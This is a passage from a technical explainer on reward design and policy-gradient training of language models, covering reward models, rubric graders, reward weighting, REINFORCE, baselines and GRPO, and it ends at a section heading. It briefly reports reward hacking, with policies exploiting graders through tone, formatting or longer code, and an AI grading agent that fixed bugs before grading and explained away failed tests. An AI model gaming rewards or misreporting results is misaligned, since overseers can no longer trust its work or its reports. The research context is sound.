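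The scores 3 and 2 are equivalent to 103 and 102, because the formula and the loss use only the difference between scores. A score of 3 therefore doesn't show that a response is good, and both responses in a pair may be bad. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the model could add 5 to every score for poems without changing its loss, so a poem's higher score doesn't show that it is better than an email. These offsets do no harm in training the policy, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt raises J by the same amount for every policy. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling them all turns a predicted 73% chance of being preferred into 88% and doubles the reward model's weight relative to any other terms developers add to the reward.

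The score also doesn't show how strongly annotators disagree. If 60 out of 100 prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B, whether 60 people love A and 40 hate it or all 100 are nearly indifferent. The formula can't represent circular preferences, which break the transitivity axiom. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 73%, the score differences add up, so A must beat C with probability 88%.

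Annotators' habits also affect the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that a reward model can learn to favour features that often accompanied approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. Replacing the annotators with an AI judge is cheaper but introduces the judge's own biases.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes precautions against some of these biases. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order in case it favoured whichever came first. The developers averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the chosen and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model couldn't treat length as a sign of quality. This gave them 66,000 pairs for training a helpfulness reward model. A second reward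 model, for safety, learned from 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

### Language models as graders

A general-purpose language model can grade a response directly if it has a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) includes rules for writing rubrics for interactive web pages. Each criterion must come from the user's request and pass or fail independently of the others. It must not require a particular variable name or programming library unless the user asked for one. The system in *AgentOmnia* (2026) grades each output with exact rules, a rubric or both, and converts the results to 0 or 1. If a rule-checking program crashes, a language model grades the output instead.

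The Qwen Team tested a rubric grader on web pages made by eight models for 671 tasks, with about 26 criteria per task. The grader's ranking of the models correlated closely with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91), but in head-to-head comparisons of pages, its choices matched human choices only 34 to 41% of the time. This is a serious weakness in a reward, because training compares single responses to the same prompt rather than whole models.

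This grader received only the code and screenshots, so it couldn't check whether a menu opened when clicked. The team then built an interactive version, in which a language model plans clicks and other actions, a browser carries them out, and another model grades the recording. Training with the interactive grader as the reward led to better test scores than training with the static ones, which a policy could partly satisfy by writing longer code.

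To grade complete software projects, the Qwen Team used an AI agent that writes its own checklist and inspects the code. They tested the agent on up to four versions of each of 104 projects and compared its scores with the results of existing test suites. The agent often read the code without running it, or tested parts of the program but never the whole. Sometimes it repaired bugs before grading or explained away failed tests. The team revised its instructions in stages to reduce these errors and stop it from reading too much code. These revisions raised the share of projects where it picked the best version from 57.9% to 67.4%. A further revision that added many more rules reduced the share to 59.6%.

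The team argues that a reward should be easy to compute at scale, reflect what the user wants, and remain accurate as the policy improves. Unit tests are easy to run and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what users want. Language-model graders cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert review is too slow. Users know what they wanted but seldom say when they get it. In a large set of conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant, 20% of the engineers' replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral.

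*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their verifiers. The monitor and the revised graders support this for open-ended coding work. The conclusion is less convincing for closed questions, because checking that 17 × 6 is 102 doesn't get harder as models improve.

### Several terms in one number

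Developers often combine several of these sources. Mistral published all the weights in the reward for its first reasoning model:

| Term | Rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The reasoning stands between one pair of markers, and the answer is in a box or code block | 0.1 if met; otherwise the total is 0 and grading stops |
| Correctness | The answer matches the reference, or the code passes all the tests | +0.9 |
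| Length | The response approaches or exceeds the maximum length | From 0 down to −0.1 |
| Language | The problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language | +0.1 |

A short response in one language earns 1.1 if its boxed answer is correct and 0.2 if it is wrong. A correct answer outside the box earns 0. The verifier cannot find an answer without the box, but the designer surely did not intend to reward a wrong boxed answer more than a correct unboxed one.

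The weights also determine how much more accurate a policy must be to make up for mixing languages. Suppose one policy always keeps to one language and has accuracy p, while another always mixes languages and has accuracy q. If both follow the format and stay short, their average rewards are 0.2 + 0.9p and 0.1 + 0.9q. The mixing policy scores higher only if its accuracy is more than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points, higher. If the bonus for keeping to one language were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the required difference would be about 33 points. Any choice of weight sets such a threshold, even if the designer hasn't considered it.

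Combining several terms in a reward can improve one result at the expense of another. In DeepSeek-R1's last training stage, the reward for reasoning prompts gives equal weight to correctness and format. The reward for general prompts combines a reward model's score with format. Both also add the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this language term kept the language consistent and hardly affected maths results, but slightly lowered coding results. The developers accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read.

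Other recipes make different choices, sometimes odd ones. In *FEVO* (2025), which trains models for finance, a correct answer earns 2, a wrong answer −1.5 and any answer in the wrong format −2, so a correct answer in the wrong format scores lower than a wrong answer in the right format. *Mental-R1* (2026), on mental health assessment, states that correctness must have a larger weight than format to avoid this order. In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), a model for autonomous driving earns more for a wrong answer after using a tool than for a right answer without one. The designers wanted the model to learn early in training that its tools work, and among answers that follow tool use, a right one earns more than twice as much as a wrong one. Still, like the can robot's gripper bonus, this rewards a means to the goal even when the goal is not reached.

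Some designers multiply reward terms instead of adding them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on long projects, grades speed improvements by multiplying two scores of 0 or 1, one for correct output and one for beating a speed threshold. *HMPO* (2026) multiplies accuracy by a score for brevity. With multiplication, a wrong answer gets no reward for being fast or short. But in *Multi-step SWE*, a correct program that is slightly too slow also gets 0, the same as a broken one.

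However large its weight, a reward term affects how responses rank only if it varies between them. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, the correctness term is the same for all of them, and the ranking depends only on other terms, such as format or language. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) address this problem in a document-transcription model by adjusting the weights of its 34 reward terms according to how much each term varies between responses.

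Developers can also use reward weights to control how a model behaves. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) have three levels of reasoning effort, which their developers produced partly by training with a different length penalty for each.

### One number at the end or one for each step

Most of these rewards are *outcome rewards*, which score only the finished response. A *process reward* scores each step. Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 as 16 × 6 + 8 = 94 + 8 = 102. Its two mistakes cancel out, since 16 × 6 is 96 and it should have added 6. An outcome reward gives this response full marks, while a process reward can mark down the faulty steps. Like other sparse rewards, an outcome reward also gives no credit for a nearly correct solution.

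Outcome rewards can still work well. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards only for correct final answers and the right format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Process rewards need a reliable judgement of every step, and human labels are expensive. A common substitute is *Monte Carlo estimation*, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step. If 4 of 16 continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.25. But a capable model may correct an error later, so a wrong step can get a high score. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls these repeated continuations impractical for long-running coding agents. It also finds that models trained to grade steps can become less reliable when the policy or the software around it changes.

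*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares step graders on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first error in a maths solution or recognise that there is none.

| Grader | Source of its training in step grading | Score (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd version | Monte Carlo estimates | 28.9 |
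| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K version | Human labels for steps | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo estimates and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| The same model after Fan and colleagues' training | Labels for whole solutions | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

In one method, the grader reasons about a solution, marks each step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't depend directly on the step marks. The step marks improved anyway, apparently because checking the steps helps the grader judge the whole solution. Training used only 3,200 labelled solutions.

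The method helped less with agents that use tools, where the same model found the first error in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7%. Fan and colleagues had predicted weaker gains where the quality of the steps is less predictive of the final result. Both tests measure how well graders find errors, not how much a policy would gain from training on their grades.

Training can also combine the two kinds of reward. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) trains models to answer factual questions with one reward for the correctness and format of the whole response and another for each sentence, based on a collection of texts. Every word in a sentence receives that sentence's reward, so training can treat a well-supported sentence differently from a poorly supported one in the same response.

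## How a reward value changes the policy

Most neural networks learn from an error that depends smoothly on their parameters, so the software can calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error. But the reward for a given answer doesn't depend on the parameters, θ. If a verifier returns 1 for the answer 102 and 0 for every other answer, it will return the same values after θ changes slightly. Only the probability of each answer changes, so training has to calculate how θ affects those probabilities.

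### Deriving the policy gradient

The objective J is a sum over trajectories, each return multiplied by its probability P(τ | θ). Its gradient takes four lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla J(\theta) &= \nabla \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau) \\
&= \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla P(\tau \mid \theta) \\
&= \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P(\tau \mid \theta) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P(\tau \mid \theta)\big]
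\end{aligned}
$$

The second line treats each return as a constant because θ affects only the probabilities. That line is correct but can't be used in practice, because nobody can list every trajectory. The third line uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, which follows from ∇log p = ∇p / p. This puts the factor P(τ | θ) back into the sum, so the sum becomes an average over the trajectories that the policy produces, and training can estimate it by sampling.

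We can check this with the can robot's fork. The robot turns left with probability p = 0.3 and gets a return of 10 when it does. The slope of log p is 1 − p = 0.7. Right turns add nothing because their return is 0. The average of return times slope is therefore 0.3 × 10 × 0.7 = 2.1, the same slope as before.

One obstacle remains. The probability of a trajectory also depends on the environment, which may be unknown:

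$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \rho(s_0)\, \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here ρ gives the probability of the starting state, and the last factor gives the probability that the environment moves to each next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain θ, so their gradients are zero, and only the policy's terms survive:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

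The estimate therefore doesn't require the frequency of locked doors as an input. Locked doors still affect it because they appear in the sampled trajectories as often as the robot encounters them.

Ronald Williams developed this method in papers of 1988 and 1992 and called it REINFORCE. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) call the calculus rule behind it trivial and show that it works for any function of a random sample. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) proved a more general result, the *policy gradient theorem*. It replaces the sampled return with the expected return after each action, and it covers tasks that never end, where the objective is the average reward per step. Changing the policy changes which states the agent visits, but the theorem's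 formula needs no separate term for this effect.

Sutton and colleagues noted that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods that predict returns, and that it had received little attention. Developers now use versions of it to train language models.

### One update by hand

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions, A, B and C. Its *logits*, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities, are all 0, so each action has a probability of 33.3%. The policy samples A and receives a reward of 1.

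For a softmax policy, the gradient of log p has a simple form, which Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods*, writes as an update rule. With learning rate α and reward R,

- the sampled action's logit rises by α × R × (1 − its probability)
- every other action's logit falls by α × R × (that action's probability).

At a learning rate of 0.3, A's logit rises by 0.3 × 1 × 2/3 = 0.2, and the other two fall by 0.3 × 1 × 1/3 = 0.1. The new probability of A is

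$$\frac{e^{0.2}}{e^{0.2} + e^{-0.1} + e^{-0.1}} = \frac{1.221}{3.031} = 40.3\%$$

The same calculation for other rewards gives:

| Reward for A | New logits (A, B, C) | Probability of A | Probability of B and of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4, −0.2, −0.2 | 47.7% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | 40.3% | 29.9% |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| −1 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 27.0% | 36.5% |

Doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. A reward of 0 changes nothing, however bad the action was. If a verifier gives a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a wrong answer becomes less likely only when some right answer becomes more likely, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

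In this example the logits are the parameters. In a neural network they are outputs, so the software works back through the network to calculate how each weight should change. The network uses the same weights for many prompts, so an update from one response also changes the probabilities of responses to other prompts.

### The loss, and reward as a weight

In code, the update comes from the loss described earlier, which for one sampled action is

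$$\text{loss} = -R \times \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

With a reward of 1 for A, the loss is −ln(1/3) = 1.10 before the update and −ln(0.403) = 0.91 afterwards. As in the fork example, the loss doesn't measure performance, and J can fall when the loss does. Suppose B would have earned 10 and C nothing. J was (1 + 10 + 0)/3 = 3.67 before the update and is 0.403 × 1 + 0.299 × 10 = 3.39 afterwards. The update lowered the loss by making A more likely, but this made B less likely, which lowered J. A small enough update raises J on average over the three possible samples, but the loss from one sample contains no information about the other actions' rewards.

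Negative rewards make the problem worse. If action A earns −1, the loss is log p, where p is the probability of A. This loss falls without limit as p approaches zero, no matter which actions become more likely instead. Driving the loss down on one batch can therefore make the policy much worse, as OpenAI's tutorial warns.

The reward enters this loss only as a weight. Davis and Recht point out that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the update looks like ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, except that the model has written the examples itself. A reward of 1 has the same effect as adding the response to the examples once, and a reward of 2 as adding it twice. A reward of 0 leaves the response out, so if none of the sampled responses is correct, the model has no examples to imitate.

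Designers can also give the network its reward as an input, for instance by including the last reward in the next observation, but the update doesn't require this. Whether a network trained this way comes to pursue reward is a separate question.

### Baselines and advantages

If A has a reward of 1 and B and C have a reward of 0, adding 10 to all three keeps A ahead by 1 but greatly changes individual updates. If the policy samples B, the reward of 10 raises B's logit by 0.3 × 10 × 2/3 = 2 and lowers the other two by 1 each. B's probability rises from 33.3% to 90.9%, even though B is one of the two worst actions.

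The average update is the same as before. The table lists the change in A's logit for each action the policy might sample. The last column shows the change after subtracting the average reward of 1/3 from each original reward.

| Sampled action | Rewards 1, 0, 0 | Rewards 11, 10, 10 | Rewards 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.200 | +2.200 | +0.133 |
| B | 0 | −1.000 | +0.033 |
| C | 0 | −1.000 | +0.033 |
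| Average | +0.067 | +0.067 | +0.067 |

The averages agree because probabilities always add up to 1. Their sum can't change, so its gradient is zero:

$$0 = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The average of ∇log π is therefore zero, and multiplying it by any constant still gives zero. So a trainer can subtract any number, called the *baseline*, from the reward without changing the expected gradient, as long as the number doesn't depend on which action the policy samples. In the table, the standard deviation of the change in A's logit is 1.51 with the inflated rewards, 0.094 with the original ones and 0.047 with the average reward as a baseline.

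Van Roy demonstrates the effect with two actions that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.94. Almost every choice earns a reward, so almost every update reinforces the action just taken. Without a baseline, the probability of choosing the better action moved erratically and didn't reliably settle. Using the running average of past rewards as a baseline made that probability rise to 1 at a reasonable speed. A very small learning rate would also have worked, but slowly.

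A good baseline is the return that the policy can expect from the current situation. Researchers write this as V(s), the *value* of the state, and write Q(s, a) for the expected return if the agent first takes action a. The difference is the *advantage*:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Suppose a model solves a maths problem in 30% of its attempts. A correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. For a problem it solves 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The negative advantage directly lowers the probability of wrong answers, and surprising results cause the largest updates.

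Trainers of language models often estimate V from several responses to the same prompt, using their average reward as the baseline. This average usually includes the response's own reward, which breaks the condition on baselines. The damage is small: Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, show that with 16 responses, the expected gradient shrinks to 15/16 of its length and keeps its direction. (Many trainers also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the objective.)

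Wei and colleagues also measured how much a baseline helps. Their *noise scale* is the variance of the gradient estimate from one trajectory, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. It is roughly the number of trajectories that must be averaged for the signal to be as large as the noise. In a simulated pendulum task with five actions per trajectory, the noise scale before training was about 70,000 without a baseline and 10 with a group average as the baseline. Most of the difference came from the average size of the rewards, as in the example with 11, 10 and 10.

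Group averages require several responses to each prompt, which leaves room for fewer prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of responses among prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Eight responses per prompt gave noisier gradients than more prompts with fewer responses each, especially when the prompts came from several subjects.

### Credit assignment

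The basic formula multiplies each action's update by the return of the whole run. The can robot's first run contained a search (+2), a second search on a low battery (−3) and a wait (+1). Its return was 0, so the formula leaves the policy unchanged, even though the second search was a mistake.

An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so including them in its update adds noise but, like a baseline, doesn't change the average gradient. Removing them leaves the *reward-to-go*, the sum of rewards from that action onwards. For the three actions it is 0, −2 and +1, so the update now discourages the second search. The problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called *credit assignment*.

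Reward-to-go does not help a language model that receives a single reward at the end, because every token has the same reward-to-go and so gets the same weight. If a 500-token response has an advantage of 0.7, the update pushes up the probability of all 500 tokens with weight 0.7, including filler words and wrong steps. When 16 × 6 + 8 = 94 + 8 = 102 earns full marks, training reinforces both wrong values. A single response gives little information about which tokens helped, but over many responses such mistakes should appear more often in failures than in successes, and the average gradient will then discourage them.

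The gradient estimate gets noisier as runs get longer. When the only reward is a final score between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues' upper limit on the estimate's variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. In their measurements with group averages, lengthening runs from 5 to 200 actions raised the noise scale from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

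A separate advantage for each step would be more informative. If a model's chance of solving a problem is 30% before a step and 90% after it, the step has an advantage of 0.6. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated these chances with Monte Carlo estimation, the same method of repeated continuations that produces process rewards, and found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success.

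These values usually come from a second network, called a *critic* or *value network*, which is trained to predict the return from each state. PPO, a widely used method, includes one. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critics were barely better than chance at picking the best of several possible next steps in maths problems. When they replaced the critic's predictions with estimates from repeated continuations, accuracy improved, and training matched the other methods' best scores up to three times faster. The extra responses made each update slower, but training needed fewer updates.

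More recent results suggest the benefit is less general. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with a method that gives every token the same advantage, training language models to complete tasks in a computer terminal. With 128 or 512 trajectories per update, PPO scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher on average. With 2,048, the methods were within 0.6 points, though each setting had only one training run. Better predictions from the critic didn't always help either. In maths, a critic given the reference solution explained 97% of the variation in results by the last token, against 53% for a critic without it, yet the trained models' accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points. Those runs relied only lightly on the critic's predictions, which may explain why better predictions made so little difference. Finer credit assignment seems most useful when trajectories are scarce, because a large batch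 can average out much of the noise.

### Reward as something to predict

Another family of methods uses rewards to train predictions and derives the policy from them. The best known is *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for each action and, in the basic version, chooses the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random choices to explore. After each step, it calculates an error:

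$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

The first two terms, the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, add up to the *target*. The update adds α × δ to the old estimate, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose the can robot estimates that searching with a full battery is worth 4. It searches, finds two cans and ends up with a low battery. There it estimates that recharging is worth 5 and searching is worth 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1,

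- the target is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5
- the error is 6.5 − 4 = 2.5
- the new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 4.25.

The effect of a reward depends on the robot's old estimate. If the search had found no cans, the target would have been 4.5 and the estimate would still have risen, to 4.05. If the old estimate had been 8, finding two cans would have lowered it to 7.85. In the policy gradient without a baseline, a positive reward always raises the sampled action's probability and a reward of 0 never changes it. Subtracting a baseline makes the two methods more alike, because the effect of a reward then depends on how it compares with the baseline.

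Q-learning also changes behaviour more abruptly. If the estimate for waiting is 4.2, the robot usually waits when the estimate for searching is 4 and usually searches once it reaches 4.25. A single update can therefore switch its usual choice, while the update worked by hand above raised the probability of A only from 33.3% to 40.3%. Sutton and colleagues gave these jumps as a reason to prefer policy gradients. They noted that a value-based method may never settle on a policy, even in simple problems, when it approximates its estimates instead of storing one for every state and action. Q-learning reduces errors in its predictions instead of following the gradient of J, so its policy is only as good as those predictions.

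*Temporal-difference learning* updates a prediction towards a reward plus a later prediction. The version in Brunskill's Stanford lecture *Policy Gradient I* (2026) predicts the value of a state without choosing a best action. In Van Roy's notes, the later prediction is the estimate for the action that the policy actually takes next, so the prediction describes the current policy. Critics can also learn this way. In a method with a critic, the same reward is part of the critic's prediction target and contributes to the weight on the policy network's update.

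### A common update that is no objective's gradient

Discounting complicates the claim that these updates follow the gradient of J. In the exact gradient of the discounted objective, the rewards that follow an action are discounted by how long after the action they arrive. The whole contribution of an action taken after t steps is also multiplied by γᵗ, because the action itself comes late. At γ = 0.99, γᵗ is below 0.01 after 500 steps.

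Programmers usually omit the outer factor, so that late actions count fully in training. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) examined the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all of them omitted it. Only one of the accompanying papers mentioned the omission.

A version of their counterexample has two forks. Turning left at the first fork leads to the second, and turning right ends the trip. Turning left at the second fork gives a reward of 1, and turning right gives 0. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of turning left at the first and second forks. Each is controlled by its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, and p₁′ and p₂′ are their derivatives with respect to those parameters.

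| Direction | Change in θ₁ | Change in θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the discounted objective, γp₁p₂ | γ p₁′ p₂ | γ p₁ p₂′ |
| Gradient of the undiscounted objective, p₁p₂ | p₁′ p₂ | p₁ p₂′ |
| The common update | γ p₁′ p₂ | p₁ p₂′ |

The common update takes its first entry from one gradient and its second from the other, and when γ < 1 it is not the gradient of any function. In the gradient of a smooth function, the rate at which θ₂ changes the first entry must equal the rate at which θ₁ changes the second. In the last row, these rates are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which are equal only if γ = 1.

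An update that isn't a gradient can still improve a policy, so Nota and Thomas also looked for a case where it makes the policy worse. In their example, the agent makes two choices that affect its reward and must choose action A with the same probability each time. Action A gives a reward of 1 at the first choice and −2 at the second, which then leads to a reward of 100. Action B gives the same rewards with the signs reversed. Always choosing A gives a total of 99, and always choosing B gives −99.

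Nota and Thomas set γ to 0, so that only the immediate reward of each action counts. The exact discounted gradient depends only on the first choice and makes A more likely. The common update also gives full weight to the second choice. A's immediate reward is higher by 2 at the first choice, but B's is higher by 4 at the second, so this update pushes the policy towards always choosing B, the worst policy under both the discounted and the undiscounted objective. A discount of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas note that similar cases exist at 0.99 if runs are long enough.

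The proof shows only that the update is not always a gradient. The outer factor makes no difference when a run has only one step. The paper's October 2026 revision also clarifies that the result doesn't cover every complete algorithm, since many reuse old data or add further terms. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective. This fits how the update is used in practice, where discounting often serves to reduce noise. Kazemnejad et al. and Wei et al. both trained their language models with γ = 1, which makes all three rows of the table the same.

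### How closely the estimates follow the gradient

An update estimated from a single batch may point in the wrong direction even when the average update points in the right one. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested this on simulated walking robots in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. Standard programs at the time estimated each gradient from about 2,000 steps. The researchers compared such estimates with a reference gradient, which for the hardest robot was calculated from ten million steps. They used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

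The similarity was low, and sometimes zero or negative. It was even lower on harder tasks and later in training. For one robot, the critic's predictions were off by about 50%, but they still helped. Agents trained without a baseline earned just over a tenth as much reward. The policies nevertheless kept improving.

An update can improve the policy even when its similarity to the true gradient is low. A small step with a similarity of 0.1 raises J by about a tenth as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. By comparison, a random direction in a network with 5,772 parameters, the size of Wei and colleagues' HalfCheetah policy, typically has a similarity of about 0.013, positive or negative. Over thousands of updates, much of the noise cancels out.

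The 2018 figures describe small batches on particular tasks. In 2026 Wei and colleagues repeated this kind of measurement with reference gradients from about two million trajectories. For an estimate without bias, they found that a simple formula predicts the similarity well:

$$\text{expected similarity} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise scale} / \text{batch size}}}$$

At HalfCheetah's noise scale of 4,032, this gives about 0.06 for a batch of 16 trajectories, 0.24 for 256, 0.71 for 4,096 and 0.97 for 65,536, so the estimate follows the gradient closely when the batch is large enough.

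Many methods replace part of the observed return with a critic's prediction. This usually makes the estimate less noisy, but biases it if the prediction is wrong. Larger batches reduce the noise but not the bias, so a critic can limit how accurate the estimate gets. In HalfCheetah, every estimate that used a critic this way had a less accurate average direction than the group-average method, and relying heavily on the critic reduced accuracy more as training went on.

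Later work also supports the finding that estimates get worse during training. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the noise exactly for REINFORCE without a baseline, on control problems simple enough to allow it. The ratio of noise to signal typically rose as the policy approached the optimum, and in some cases grew without limit. The best policy in those problems doesn't vary its actions at random, and as the policy becomes less random, the samples provide less information about which change would help. Updates can then become unstable when the policy is close to optimal.

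Measurements on language models are rarer. *GradAlign* (2026), a method for choosing training problems, scores each problem by how closely its gradient matches the gradient from a separate set of problems. Its developers calculated the scores twice for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with fresh responses each time. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. The correlation measures how repeatable the scores are, not how close each gradient is to the true gradient, but it suggests that a single problem's gradient is very noisy at the 8 or 16 responses that trainers often use.

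Training still works under these conditions. Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 800 updates, using a group average as the baseline. With only four responses per update, the model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 20.0% to 40.3%. With 1,024 responses per update, it reached 48.3%.

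## What the adjusted update actually maximises

The algorithms that train language models alter the plain policy gradient, usually to make training faster or more stable. Some alterations, such as subtracting a baseline, leave the gradient's average direction unchanged. Others change that direction, so the algorithm maximises something other than J.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

DeepSeek's researchers introduced *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) in 2024, and many developers now use it to train models on problems with checkable answers. It uses the average reward of a group of G answers to the same prompt as the baseline, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

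$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose a model gives 8 answers and 2 of them are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
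|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | no update |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no update | – |

If all 8 answers are right or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. With a success rate of p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is less than 1% at p = 50% but 66% at p = 5%.

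Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what the division does to a single group. If k of the G answers are correct, the update for that prompt is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here s̄₊ is the average of ∇log π over the correct answers, s̄₋ is the same average over the wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, the 2 correct answers have a total weight of 2 × 1.73 / 8 = 0.433, which equals σ, and the 6 wrong ones have a total weight of −0.433. Without dividing by σ, the factor would be σ² instead of σ. A group with 1 correct answer out of 8 would then count 44% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 66% with the division. Bay and Yearick call σ the size of the update, which is slightly too strong, because the size also depends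 on how far apart s̄₊ and s̄₋ are.

In 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed removing the division, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". This leaves the ordinary group-average baseline, so the average update again points along the gradient of J. They also removed a second division, by answer length, which spreads a wrong answer's penalty over its tokens. With that division, each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a 100-token one gets.

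DAPO (*Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization*) discards groups in which every answer has the same reward and samples more until the batch is full. The effect on the objective depends on how the replacements are chosen. If they are new questions from the same distribution, the average update gets larger but keeps its direction. If the program instead resamples the same question until it gets a mixed group, meaning one whose answers have different rewards, very hard and very easy questions gain weight. At a success rate of 5%, only 34% of groups of 8 are mixed, so the question's average update roughly triples, whereas at 50% it hardly changes.

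To estimate how much these choices matter, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of groups would produce no update with 8 answers per group, and 17% even with 64. About 11% of the problems were always or never solved, and Bay and Yearick assume that these produce no update at any group size. This probably overstates the share of groups without an update, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% goes unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time.

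The division also moves weight towards very easy and very hard problems. In very large groups, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of 8, the division raised their share by less, from 14.3% to 17.0%, because such problems often produce uniform groups. After 150 simulated updates, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of questions was 99% with GRPO and 88% without the division. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Each simulated question had its own parameter, so learning one could not affect another, whereas in a real network it can help or harm the others.

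### Three functions of the success rate

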